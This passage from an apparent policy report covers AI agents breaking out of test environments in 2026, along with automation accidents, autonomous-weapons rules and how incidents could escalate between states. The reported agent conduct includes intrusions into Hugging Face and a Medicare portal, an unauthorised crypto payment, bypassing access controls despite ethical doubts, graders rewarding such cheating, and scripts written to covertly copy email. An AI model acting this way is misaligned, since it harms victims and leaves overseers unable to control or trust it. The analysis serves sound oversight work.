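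OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August but did not email Services Australia until 10 September. The email went to an address where members of the public report security flaws, and nobody read it for almost 36 hours. Another week passed before the news reached the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, accepted at a parliamentary hearing that the agency might never have found the intrusion by itself, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

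### Other cases and their delays

Outsiders uncovered some of the other incidents. In September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, reported that OpenAI's agents had made about 17,000 posts on a German software wiki that had received around 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI then admitted it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such cases.

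On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its models had used websites of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and data from the Census Bureau in unexpected ways. The data were public, and OpenAI found no sign that the models had entered accounts or changed anything at the SEC. The Siasat Daily's *OpenAI says models engaged with US govt sites in 'unexpected ways'* also reports that Transluce, an independent research lab, traced a failed hacking attempt on a Department of Education website to agents that appeared to be OpenAI's. The department found no effect on its systems. These cases were much less serious than the Medicare breach, and reading public pages is not a break-in.

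In a more serious case on 26 June, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and made an unauthorised payment to complete a task. OpenAI discovered this in September, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026).

Other developers have had similar problems. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during misconfigured security tests dating back to April. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that Meta has said its systems hacked into places they shouldn't have. *OpenAI's models accessed US govt websites including US census and SEC data*, by Metz, Stone and Bleiberg, also mentions hacks by models from Google's DeepMind. The Meta and Google cases occurred during tests run with the security firm Irregular.

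| Incident | Entry | What the agents reached | Victim noticed | Developer knew | Others learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | The organisations' systems | – | By 30 July | Public: 30 July |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 19 June | Non-public data and program files | 11 September, from OpenAI's email | By 12 August | Government: 10 September; public: by 25 September |
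| Cryptocurrency wallet (OpenAI) | 26 June | Funds in the wallet | – | September | Public: mid-October |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | Private source code and test answers | By 16 July | 20 July | Public: 16 July |
| US government sites (OpenAI) | Summer | Public data | – | By 25 September | Public: 25 September |

OpenAI identified its own agents as the intruders nine days after the Hugging Face intrusion began and four days after Hugging Face announced the hack. In the Medicare case, OpenAI emailed Australia 83 days after the break-in. It had taken up to 54 days to find out what its agent had done, then at least 29 more to tell Australia. Kwon said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and had since learned to inform victims even with partial information.

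The delay was probably shorter because Hugging Face's own security team noticed the intruder. If the team had missed it, OpenAI might still have traced the suspicious activity of 19 July, but nobody would have been looking for the culprit. A small agency or waterworks that does not watch its systems closely would depend on the developer to find and report an intrusion.

### Why the agents went beyond their tasks

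Most of these cases happened because an agent kept trying to complete a task after it had run out of permitted ways to do so. Poorly configured test environments then gave some agents access to real systems instead of only simulated ones.

Training may have encouraged this persistence. A model in training receives a score for its work, often from another AI model. If the grader checks only the answer, a model that stole the answer can score as well as one that worked it out. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, thinks earlier training rewarded this kind of cheating and so contributed to the Hugging Face attack.

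Forlini describes a case that supports his argument, in which an internal OpenAI model got round a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. Its written reasoning contained repeated doubts about whether this was ethical, but it carried on. The grader did not consistently flag the behaviour and marked some of the resulting answers as correct. This shows that a grader can reward an intrusion, though it doesn't prove that such rewards caused the intrusion at Hugging Face.

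Safety training might have side effects. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, although it never ran them. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* quotes the company's tentative explanation that training the model to resist prompt injection might have caused the behaviour.

The Hugging Face attack is weak evidence about how an ordinary customer's agent would behave, because OpenAI had told the models in the ExploitGym test to hack and had removed their safeguards. The Medicare agent is stronger evidence because its task was to look up health spending, though it too was an internal model without the usual safeguards. Kwon called its break-in "not super-sophisticated", so a weakly protected website may be at risk from agents with far less skill than the ones that attacked Hugging Face.

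### How common the incidents are

OpenAI's disclosure page listed 19 incidents by mid-October 2026. Ten days earlier, the company said it had notified more than 100 organisations. California claims that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents over 80 times during testing. These figures count different things. One incident can affect several organisations, and OpenAI says a notification may concern only a design weakness in the recipient's website. The cases California cites may not all meet the stricter definition of a United Nations scientific panel, which describes loss of control as a situation where people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop a system.

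The review that found the Medicare breach covered "billions" of agent runs. Eighty losses of control in two billion runs would be a rate of one in 25 million. At that rate, a developer that carries out billions of runs would still have dozens of such incidents. The true rate for agents with internet access could be much higher, since many runs may have had no such access and the review is unfinished. In October, OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day on the review and expected it to take months.

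Nearly all these figures come from the developer. Reuters found that OpenAI had acknowledged some incidents only after outsiders reported them, so the disclosed cases are probably an undercount. But OpenAI has looked harder for incidents than most companies since July and publishes what it finds, so its long list is poor evidence that its agents misbehave more often than a competitor's.

### What the victim sees

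Until a developer discloses that its agent was responsible, the victim has to work from its own logs. Hugging Face could see from its logs that an intruder had used stolen credentials, gained wider access and copied private code, as a spy would. The company could tell that "an autonomous AI agent system" was responsible, but this did not narrow the suspects much, because human attackers also use AI agents. By the time OpenAI contacted the company, someone had alerted the FBI.

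The agent's behaviour did not reveal its purpose either. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the incident, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously while it worked out what it could do. This is reassuring in hindsight, but during the intrusion the same caution could have looked like that of a professional trying to stay unnoticed.

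The activity was not directly traceable to OpenAI either. The agents had also used accounts on other services that belonged to uninvolved people, and had relayed traffic through one of those accounts. Even after months of publicity, Transluce could not clearly attribute some of the activity it found on US federal and state websites to OpenAI or anyone else.

None of these incidents led to a clash between states. The known government victims were the United States, where the developers are based, and Australia, a close ally. Both had good reason to accept an American company's explanation. A government on bad terms with the United States might be less willing to believe that an American agent had broken into its health ministry by accident.

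### Lawsuits and inquiries

Attorneys general of 15 American states demanded answers from OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (2026). California sued OpenAI on 16 November. *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the state accuses the company of violating the Unfair Competition Law by testing a dangerous product without proper safeguards and misleading the public about it. California also calls the company's conduct a public nuisance, and wants the court to impose financial penalties and make OpenAI change its practices.

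California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the attack was "entirely foreseeable". An OpenAI team knew in May that models were escaping onto the internet, which supports his claim. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. This may be true, but it does not address the charge that OpenAI neglected its own warnings.

Two days later Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, confirmed a criminal investigation into OpenAI and other AI companies over signs that their agents had entered banks' networks. *Arizona điều tra OpenAI về AI agent tự hành* (2026), from the Vietnamese outlet Soha, says that Mayes did not name the banks or the other companies and that her office has not decided whether to bring charges. The article also says that OpenAI had not commented on California's lawsuit, but the company had answered NPR, so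 the article's account of the Arizona case should be treated with some caution.

In Australia, Kwon opened the parliamentary hearing of 6 October with an apology. The committee's chair, Jo Briskey, called the Medicare incident "utterly unacceptable". By then, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five Australian federal and state government websites. Anthropic told the same hearing that it knew of no such cases involving its own models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that the government set up a task force to investigate. The government is also considering whether the breach broke Australian law, and plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

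One proposal would require developers to report AI-related security incidents, and OpenAI says it would welcome this. If the law had allowed three days from discovery, OpenAI would have had to report the Medicare breach by 15 August, at least 26 days earlier than it did. But the rule would not have shortened the weeks before OpenAI found the breach in its records on 12 August. Developers can shorten the delay before discovery only by monitoring agents while they run. OpenAI says it has extended its monitoring to all reinforcement-learning and evaluation traffic, and has blocked its models from the live internet during training and evaluation.

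## Automatic systems that fire, trip or shut down by mistake

The agents that broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal copied data, but an automatic system that controls a missile, a circuit breaker or a pump can do physical damage, and it can malfunction without an attack. Accidental activation means that a weapon, protective device or automated program acts when nobody intended it to.

Sometimes the cause is carelessness. On 9 March 2022 an Indian Air Force crew accidentally launched a BrahMos cruise missile, which flew about 124 km into Pakistan and came down near the town of Mian Channu. It was apparently unarmed and killed nobody. India first blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance, but an inquiry then found that three officers had departed from standard procedure, and the government dismissed them. The air force later told a court that the crew had failed to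 unplug connectors.

Automation can also cause mistakes when a warning system raises a false alarm about a rare event, two automatic systems trigger each other, or a faulty update reaches thousands of sites before anyone notices.

### Why most alarms about rare events are false

Suppose a warning system repeatedly checks for incoming missiles, and the chance of an attack at any one check is one in a million. Its sensor detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm in one of every 10,000 checks. In 100 million checks there would be about 100 attacks, and the sensor would detect about 99 of them. It would also give about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 1% of its alarms would be real.

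The general rule is

odds of an attack after the alarm = odds before × d/f

where d is the share of attacks the sensor detects and f is its false-alarm rate. Here d/f is 0.99/0.0001, or 9,900, which turns odds of one to a million into roughly one to a hundred. If a second, independent sensor of the same quality also raises the alarm, the odds rise by another factor of 9,900, to about 98 to one in favour of an attack.

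| In 100 million checks | Attacks detected | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 99 | 10,000 | 1% |
| Two independent sensors, both must agree | 98 | 1 | 99% |
| Two sensors, 1% of false alarms have a shared cause | 98 | 101 | 49% |
| Two sensors, all false alarms have a shared cause | 98 | 10,000 | 1% |

The second sensor gives much less protection against false alarms if even a few of them have a cause that affects both sensors. If an attacker can send the same false data to both, as spoofers do with satellite navigation, the sensors' agreement is not evidence that their readings are correct.

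On 9 November 1979, data from a training tape accidentally got into the live warning system at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air-defence command, and screens there showed a large Soviet missile attack. Screens at the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command showed the same attack, but only because they received the same data. Fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command plane, though he was not aboard. Officers then checked directly with the radar and satellite stations, found no missiles, and called off the alarm after about six minutes.

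In 1983, a Soviet satellite system apparently registered sunlight reflecting off high clouds as the flare of missile engines. It reported one launch and then four more. Stanislav Petrov reasoned that a real American first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and he reported the alarm as a malfunction. Ground radar did not confirm the launches. The four extra reports added little evidence of an attack, since they probably had the same cause as the first.

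The one-in-a-million chance is also a guess, because nobody can measure how likely a nuclear attack is. In a crisis, officers may reasonably think an attack much more likely. If they put the chance at one in a thousand, a single alarm from the same sensor would raise it to 91%. A sensor whose false alarms did no harm in quiet years could therefore convince officers during a crisis that an attack was under way.

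### Systems that provoke each other

Suppose two states' automatic defences answer each other, each with r times the force it has just met. After n responses, the force is

rⁿ × the original force

Ten responses multiply the force about sixfold if r is 1.2, and reduce it to about a tenth if r is 0.8. At one response per second, the sixfold increase would take ten seconds, too little time for an officer to work out what is going on.

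This can happen even if neither state has an aggressive policy. If both intend to answer in kind but their sensors overestimate the incoming force by 20%, r is 1.2. If the two systems respond differently, the outcome depends on the product of their factors. For example, if one side answers with 1.5 times the force and the other with 0.6 times, each full exchange multiplies the force by 0.9, so it gradually dies away. A state can therefore sometimes stop the spiral by restraining its own system, even if the other state leaves its system unchanged.

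The best-documented example of such feedback is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices fell by several per cent within minutes and recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. The two American market regulators traced it to a fund company's program that was selling 75,000 stock-index futures, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-frequency trading programs bought some of the contracts and rapidly resold them to each other, which raised the volume and made the fund's program sell faster.

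In one 14-second period, the high-frequency programs traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The exchange's software then paused trading in the contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover.

The exchange disputed that one large sale had caused the crash. American prosecutors later charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader who had placed large orders he intended to cancel. He pleaded guilty in 2016. His fake orders fed false data to other traders' programs, so an attacker may be able to worsen a feedback loop he did not create.

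Electricity grids can fail in a similar way. A protective relay disconnects, or "trips", a power line when the current is dangerously high. Suppose three lines each carry 80 megawatts and can safely carry 100. If one relay trips its line by mistake, the other two lines have to carry 120 each, so their relays correctly trip them as well, and the area loses power. The operator could prevent this by running each line at 65 megawatts, since the two remaining lines would then carry 97.5 each, but the three lines would deliver only 195 megawatts in normal operation instead of 240.

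### One update, 8.5 million computers

On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent a small configuration file to Windows computers running Falcon, its software for detecting intruders. The file made Falcon look for 21 inputs when the software supplied only 20, so Falcon tried to read memory it should not have touched, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's checking program should have caught the error, but it was faulty too.

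CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that by then it had crashed about 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Airlines, hospitals, banks and broadcasters lost services. Many of the computers crashed again each time they restarted, so technicians had to repair them by hand.

If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to a random 1% of those computers and waited 78 minutes, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The company has since introduced staged releases, but these make most customers wait longer for protection against a new attack. That delay matters more now that AI can turn a published patch into a working exploit.

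A faulty update to a fleet of identical drones or a region's pump controllers could spread in the same way. AI may also write the faulty update. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction, in force since 8 September 2026, that requires human review and approval of any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions. AI-written code must also go through the same or similar security testing as human-written code. Required review makes such a failure less likely, but CrowdStrike's file also went through a check, so a staged release is still needed.

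### What a learned component would change

All five cases were failures of conventional automation or of procedure. The causes were a training tape, a satellite system's misreading of sunlight, a set of connectors, trading programs with fixed rules and a configuration file. Falcon uses machine learning to recognise malware, but a different part of it failed. The cases show how automatic systems go wrong, but not whether machine-learning systems would go wrong more or less often.

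A learned system might do better in some respects. With enough examples of sunlit clouds, it could learn to ignore them. Horowitz and colleagues point out that automation has made airliners and nuclear power plants safer and more reliable, and they think it could give leaders more time in a crisis if used properly.

The main difficulty is unfamiliar input. A false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 applies to the conditions in which engineers tested the system. If a kind of cloud missing from the training data appeared, the system might raise an alarm at every check until the cloud passed. A second model doesn't necessarily help, because two models trained on the same archive are likely to make some of the same mistakes.

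A model's stated confidence can also mislead. Suppose engineers train a missile detector on equal numbers of attacks and harmless events, and it assigns 99% confidence to an alert. Even if that figure is accurate for the training mix, the chance of an attack is only about one in 10,000 when the true odds of attacks to harmless events are one to a million. An officer who sees "99%" on the screen has no reason to suspect this unless someone has explained it.

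People may defer to a machine, a tendency called automation bias. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) summarises a workshop of 30 specialists, who noted that people will follow a machine's instructions even when they can see good reasons not to. The specialists also warned that people lose skills they no longer use, and might panic if the system failed.

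Human approval is a weaker safeguard when people defer to the machine. Suppose an officer approves every real alarm but also 90% of false ones. With the single sensor, the officer's approval raises the chance that an alarm is real only from about 1.0% to 1.1%. Petrov was useful because he had knowledge that the computer did not use, such as what a first strike would probably look like.

The workshop's participants counted early warning among the lower-risk uses of AI in nuclear command. The United States already uses rule-based AI there to combine data from several command centres. The false alarms of 1979 and 1983 both began in warning systems, which is a reason to doubt this judgement, but the participants mostly had in mind simple programs that merge data and were more worried about generative AI. They also feared that AI analysis meant to give leaders more time could encourage them to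 decide faster.

### Safeguards and what they cost

In the two-sensor example, independent confirmation removes nearly all the false alarms but misses one more attack in every hundred. Confirmation also takes time, because ground radar can't detect a distant missile until it rises above the horizon. The two sensors should work on different physical principles and use separate data links and, if possible, separate software. This makes them more expensive to buy and maintain.

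Engineers can also limit what a model may command. At a water plant, for example, the pump controller can reject unsafe settings, and it could also reject any change of more than 5% a minute. But the plant might need to speed up its pumps faster than that in a flood, so someone must be able to override the limit, and an intruder could abuse that override.

A delay between an automatic decision and the action gives people time to intervene. If the two states' defences each waited five minutes before responding, ten responses would take 50 minutes instead of ten seconds. Such a delay is impractical against some threats. A drone flying at 30 metres per second covers 300 metres during a ten-second delay, so even that could be too long for a base that detects it late.

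The Pentagon has recently given more weight to the risk of delay, at least when it approves new equipment. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a September 2026 memo on defences against drones, under which commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment. The armed services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. This rule is sensible for a net gun but harder to apply to a machine-learning system, because retraining can change the system's behaviour in ways nobody has noticed, so officials may not realise that it needs another review.

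Circuit breakers stop automatic action once it passes a set limit. The exchange's five-second pause in 2010 was one, and an automatic defence could stop after a fixed number of shots until an officer restarted it. But in January 2016 China introduced a breaker that ended share trading for the day after a 7% fall. It ended trading early twice in its first week, and regulators suspended it, partly because investors seemed to be rushing to sell before trading stopped. Stopping a trading program loses money, and stopping a water plant can be dangerous because it may leave a hospital without water. An attacker who knows the limit can also trigger it on purpose.

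Manual fallback means that people can run the equipment without the automatic system. The owner has to pay for staff, hand controls and regular practice that may seem pointless for years. Without practice, staff may be unable to run the equipment by hand when they need to. Running a plant manually for one shift a month would soon show whether its staff still know how.

### The guidance for industrial plants

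On 3 December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries published joint advice for owners of critical infrastructure, CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). Its four principles are that owners should understand AI's risks and train their staff accordingly; check that AI suits the task before connecting it to physical equipment; set up governance with clear responsibilities and continued testing; and build in oversight and fail-safes so that people can step in.

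CISA and its partners list model drift and bypassed safety processes among the dangers. Drift happens when the plant changes but the model does not. A model that learned the vibrations of a new pump may treat ordinary wear as a fault and shut the pump down. A bypass happens when the AI's commands reach the equipment without the usual safety checks, for example because an engineer has connected the model directly to a valve.

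The agencies also advise against using language models to make safety decisions in such plants, and they leave people responsible for safety. This is stricter than asking for a person to supervise the model, and supervisors' tendency to defer to the model supports the stricter approach. But the guidance is voluntary, and a small waterworks may lack the staff to follow it.

### The American rule on autonomous weapons

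The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, first issued in November 2012. The Federation of American Scientists reported at the time that the directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by a human operator. The directive aims to make failures that lead to unintended attacks less likely and less harmful. The possible causes it lists include human error, malfunctions, coding errors and enemy cyber attacks, so it treats accidents and hacking as parts of the same problem.

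The January 2023 version of the US Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not require a person to approve each shot. A weapon should attack only within the time and area its commander intended, and otherwise stop or request the operator's input. Senior officials must review an autonomous weapon before development and again before deployment, unless it is exempt. The exemptions cover some supervised weapons that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks. Operators of these weapons may have only seconds to correct a mistake.

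Outsiders can't easily tell how well the review works. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that the Pentagon refused to discuss it for any particular weapon. The main requirement, "appropriate levels of human judgment," has never been clearly defined, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes.

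On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered a new version of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* points out that the directive had never had a fixed revision schedule before. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, though it may have issued one without announcing it.

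NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April without telling the public. People currently initiate actions, but the doctrine says that future systems may let AI initiate them while people monitor. A Pentagon official said that a human is always "in the loop" for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The official was describing current practice, so this does not contradict what the doctrine says about future systems.

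Senator Ruben Gallego questioned the 90-day deadline in a letter to the Pentagon and asked how the new directive would prevent autonomous weapons from firing on American troops (Gallego, 2026). He also warned that a foreign adversary might manipulate a hastily introduced weapon to cause an incident that could make the United States lose access to bases or airspace. Causing such a loss is a plausible motive for an attack in peacetime, when the United States needs other countries' permission to use their territory. The letter gives no example of such an attack.

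Congress may make the rules stricter. A draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June would write the directive's review into law and require that people can supervise autonomous weapons, intervene and take manual control. It would also set up a register of failures and near misses, which could eventually provide some of the missing evidence on how often learned systems go wrong. The bill would forbid using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, but not for choosing nuclear targets. The Arms Control Association adds that the office responsible for testing these weapons faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds. The bill was not yet final in early October, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

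The Pentagon is preparing to use many more autonomous weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it plans to have a new Autonomous Warfare Command ready for initial operations by 1 October 2027. The Pentagon's oversight staff has not grown to match. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials from ten military AI projects, some of them still at an early stage. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment.

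Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to show how common these gaps are. But a learned system that nobody monitors could drift for months before its first false alarm. In 2023, the Pentagon division that helps teach staff the principles had permission to hire ten people. By February 2026 it had hired three, and the auditors thought it unlikely to fill the other posts.

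## How an intrusion or a false signal could become a crisis between states

A weapon that fires by mistake, or an intruder in a ministry's network, at first harms only one state. The incident becomes a crisis between states when that state's government blames another government, believes it acted on purpose, and responds in a way the other government can't ignore. If any of these steps doesn't happen, the incident doesn't become a crisis. If, for illustration, escalation takes five steps and each has a one in ten chance of happening once the earlier ones have, only one incident in 100,000 becomes a crisis. But tension between two states makes every step more likely. If each chance rises to one in two, one incident in 32 becomes a crisis. Many harmless incidents in calm years are therefore weak evidence that the same kind of incident would be harmless when tension is high.

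| How it starts | What happens next | Where the chain can stop |
|---|---|---|
| A spy enters a network | The owner finds the intruder, takes the spying for preparation and readies an attack of its own | The owner looks for tools that only a saboteur would need |
| An intruder enters a network that carries both conventional and nuclear orders | The owner fears for its nuclear weapons and moves them, and the rival sees this and raises its own alert | The owner confirms that another link to its forces still works |
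| A third party plants false evidence | The state that receives it acts against the state it points to | The receiving state checks the evidence against its own sources |
| An AI agent breaks in without orders | The victim traces it to a foreign company, blames that company's government and retaliates | The developer recognises its agent, and the victim believes the explanation |
| An attack has no clear source | Leaders think they can't afford to wait and act against the likeliest suspect | Leaders find that they can safely wait |

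### Spying that looks like preparation for an attack

Suppose the coastguard finds that someone has been copying data from the strait system for a month. The intruder may be a spy, or a saboteur who needs the same access months before an attack. Ben Buchanan's 2016 book *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* describes how a government may break into a rival's network purely to find out what attacks the rival is planning. The rival can't see this motive, so it feels threatened and breaks into more networks itself. Both governments end up less secure, although neither wanted a fight.

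The formula for alarms also applies to intrusions. If saboteurs and spies leave the same traces, finding those traces does not change the odds that the intruder is planning an attack rather than spying. A government that already expected an attack will still expect one, and may wrongly treat the intrusion as proof.

Governments mostly tolerate spying. In 2015 the United States discovered that hackers, whom officials linked to China, had copied the personal records of more than 21 million people from the agency that manages federal employees. The director of national intelligence said one had to "kind of salute" the Chinese for it.

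Governments worry more about an intrusion when the target holds little worth stealing. In February 2024, American agencies and their allies warned that a Chinese group called Volt Typhoon had entered the networks of American communications, energy, transport and water companies. They concluded that it was preparing to disrupt these services in a future crisis, partly because the choice of targets didn't fit ordinary espionage. China denied involvement. Even then, the intrusion didn't lead to a crisis. The United States limited its known response to removing the group's malware from hundreds of routers, warning the owners and accusing China publicly.

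### Computers that serve both nuclear and conventional forces

James Acton uses the word entanglement for the links between a state's nuclear and conventional forces, such as a satellite or command network that serves both. In *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018), he argues that these links could turn a conventional conflict into a nuclear one without either side intending it. For example, American early-warning satellites can detect both nuclear missiles heading for the United States and conventional missiles fired in a regional war. An enemy might blind them to protect its conventional missiles, and the United States might mistake this for the start of a nuclear attack.

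A peacetime crisis could begin when a spy looking for fleet movements breaks into a network without knowing that it also carries nuclear orders. A human operator might have a list of networks to avoid, but an AI agent that tries every password it finds could cross from the conventional part of the network to the nuclear part before anyone decided that it should. The victim would see only an intruder in its nuclear command, so the good intentions of the agent's owner would not help much.

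Taking control of nuclear weapons by hacking would be very hard. Lindsay, in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, writes that the difficulties of gaining remote access to nuclear command and controlling it covertly "cannot be overstated". But he warns that an attempt could confuse decision makers or lead them to miscalculate in a crisis. Johnson and Krabill add that the belief that a rival could disable missiles before launch would be destabilising, even if the rival could not do it.

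*Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (2026) argues that a highly centralised command node makes a network more efficient but can create incentives for deliberate nuclear escalation, while entanglement and complexity make inadvertent escalation more likely. A state that spreads the node's work over many linked computers may therefore reduce the first risk but increase the second. It no longer has a single point that an enemy could destroy, but its engineers may find it harder to tell what an intruder can reach.

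### False evidence from a third party

In the first of two fictional scenarios, Johnson and Krabill imagine that State A wants two rivals to fight. It hires hackers to make a deepfake, a false recording generated by AI, of State B's commanders planning a surprise attack on State C. The hackers leak it into the AI system that State C uses to sort intelligence. State C takes action against State B, and State B retaliates.

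State C has a good chance of stopping this chain of events, because a surprise attack would involve aircraft, ships or missiles that C can look for by satellite. If the images show B's forces in their usual places, the recording looks doubtful. This check is weaker when B is holding a military exercise, so a clever forger would release the recording during one.

Fabricated reports have already caused trouble between states without the use of AI. In December 2016 a website published an invented threat by an Israeli minister to destroy Pakistan with nuclear weapons. Pakistan's defence minister replied on Twitter that Israel had forgotten Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Israel's defence ministry said the story was false, and the matter ended there.

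In May 2017 hackers planted false quotations from the emir of Qatar on the website of the country's news agency. Qatar quickly said that the site had been hacked, but media in neighbouring states kept reporting the quotations. Within two weeks Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain and Egypt had cut diplomatic and transport links with Qatar, and they did not restore them until January 2021. The four states had older quarrels with Qatar, so the hack was probably more a trigger than the underlying cause. A government can easily disprove a forgery, but the proof prevents a crisis only if the other government is willing to accept it.

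Johnson and Krabill also suggest that an attacker could corrupt an early-warning system during training, which could make the whole system unreliable, not just one warning. A state that discovered this might ignore a true alarm.

### An airliner mistaken for a military aircraft

In the second scenario, State B has an air-defence system that recognises targets automatically while a person supervises it. State A tampers with the inputs to the system's sensors and recognition software, so that the software labels an airliner as a military target. The supervisor does not notice in time, and the system fires.

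1. **State A alters the input.** It needs access to State B's network, or enough knowledge of the recognition model to design an adversarial example. If it has neither, the attack probably fails here.
2. **The software mislabels the airliner.** State B can compare the label with flight plans, civilian radar and a radio call to the pilots. The aircraft's own position broadcast helps less, because an attacker can forge it.
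3. **The supervisor lets the attack go ahead.** In this scenario the altered image would be unlikely to fool a human eye, so a supervisor who looks at the picture could stop the attack, given enough time.
4. **The weapon fires.** After this point the passengers are dead, and only the political response is still open.
5. **Another state responds.** The state that lost its citizens sees State B's missile. State B may see only its own mistake, and State A may stay hidden.

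The supervisor's time depends on how far away the aircraft is when the radar first detects it. An airliner flies at roughly 250 metres per second. If the radar detects it 100 kilometres away, the supervisor has 400 seconds before it arrives. If hills hide it until it is 20 kilometres away, the supervisor has 80 seconds, and a weapon with a limited range may have to fire well before then. A second person or a second sensor is therefore much more useful at a site where the radar can detect aircraft from far away.

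Air defences have shot down airliners by mistake without any tampering. In 1983 a Soviet fighter destroyed a Korean airliner that had strayed over Soviet territory, killing 269 people. In 1988 an American cruiser fighting Iranian gunboats mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter jet and shot it down, killing 290. On 8 January 2020, three weeks before Johnson and Krabill published their scenario, an Iranian air-defence crew shot down a Ukrainian airliner, killing 176. Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq a few hours earlier and was expecting retaliation.

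None of these disasters started a war, which is fairly strong evidence that governments can respond to even a terrible mistake without going to war. But in all three cases the world soon knew who had fired and had no hidden attacker to look for. If State B said that somebody had deceived its software, the bereaved state would have trouble telling whether this was the truth or an excuse.

### An agent that nobody sent

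In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, intruders broke into computers at several American military bases. Some of the traffic passed through the United Arab Emirates, and officials suspected Iraq. Investigators soon traced the intrusions to two teenagers in California and a young Israeli who had been coaching them. The American government had time to investigate because the intruders had not damaged anything its forces urgently needed.

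An AI agent that leaves its test environment could put another government in the same position. The United States and Australia had good reason to believe an American company in 2026, but a hostile government would notice that a company acting as cover for American intelligence would give the same explanation, so the explanation alone would be weak evidence. Complete logs would be better evidence because outside investigators could compare them with the victim's own, but the developer might be reluctant to hand them over.

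States can also exploit this doubt. Kunertova notes that AI and autonomy make it easier to plausibly deny responsibility. If governments become used to hearing about runaway agents, one of them may send an agent on purpose and call it an accident, which would make later honest explanations harder to believe.

### Finding the culprit in time

Attribution usually takes much longer than an attack. In June 2017 the NotPetya malware spread from Ukraine to companies around the world and did about $10 billion of damage, by an American government estimate. The United States and Britain publicly blamed the Russian military in February 2018. That same month, malware that copied features of North Korean programs disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea. Researchers exposed the imitation within weeks, but the United States did not charge the Russian officers it held responsible until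 October 2020.

Johnson and Krabill report that NORAD operators have less than three minutes to assess the first signs of an incoming nuclear attack. They think it would be almost impossible to detect and authenticate an AI-enhanced attack on nuclear systems in the time available for deciding on a strike, let alone attribute it.

How sure a government needs to be depends on what it fears most. Let H be the harm of retaliating against an innocent state, N the harm of leaving a guilty one unanswered, and p the probability that the suspect is guilty. Retaliation does less expected harm than waiting only if

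p > H / (H + N)

If retaliating against the wrong state would be nine times as bad as failing to retaliate against the right one, the government needs to be more than 90% sure who attacked. But if its leaders fear that the attack will soon cut them off from their nuclear forces, and waiting therefore seems as bad as retaliating against the wrong state, the threshold falls to 50%. This fear lowers the standard of proof even though the evidence has not changed, so uncertain attribution and entanglement are more dangerous together than either is alone.

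Most attacks on civilian systems do not put leaders under this kind of pressure. If a port's computers fail, the port has to restore them quickly, but the government can take months to decide whom to blame. Leaders may still feel rushed by the press or parliament, but they can resist that pressure.

### The record of restraint

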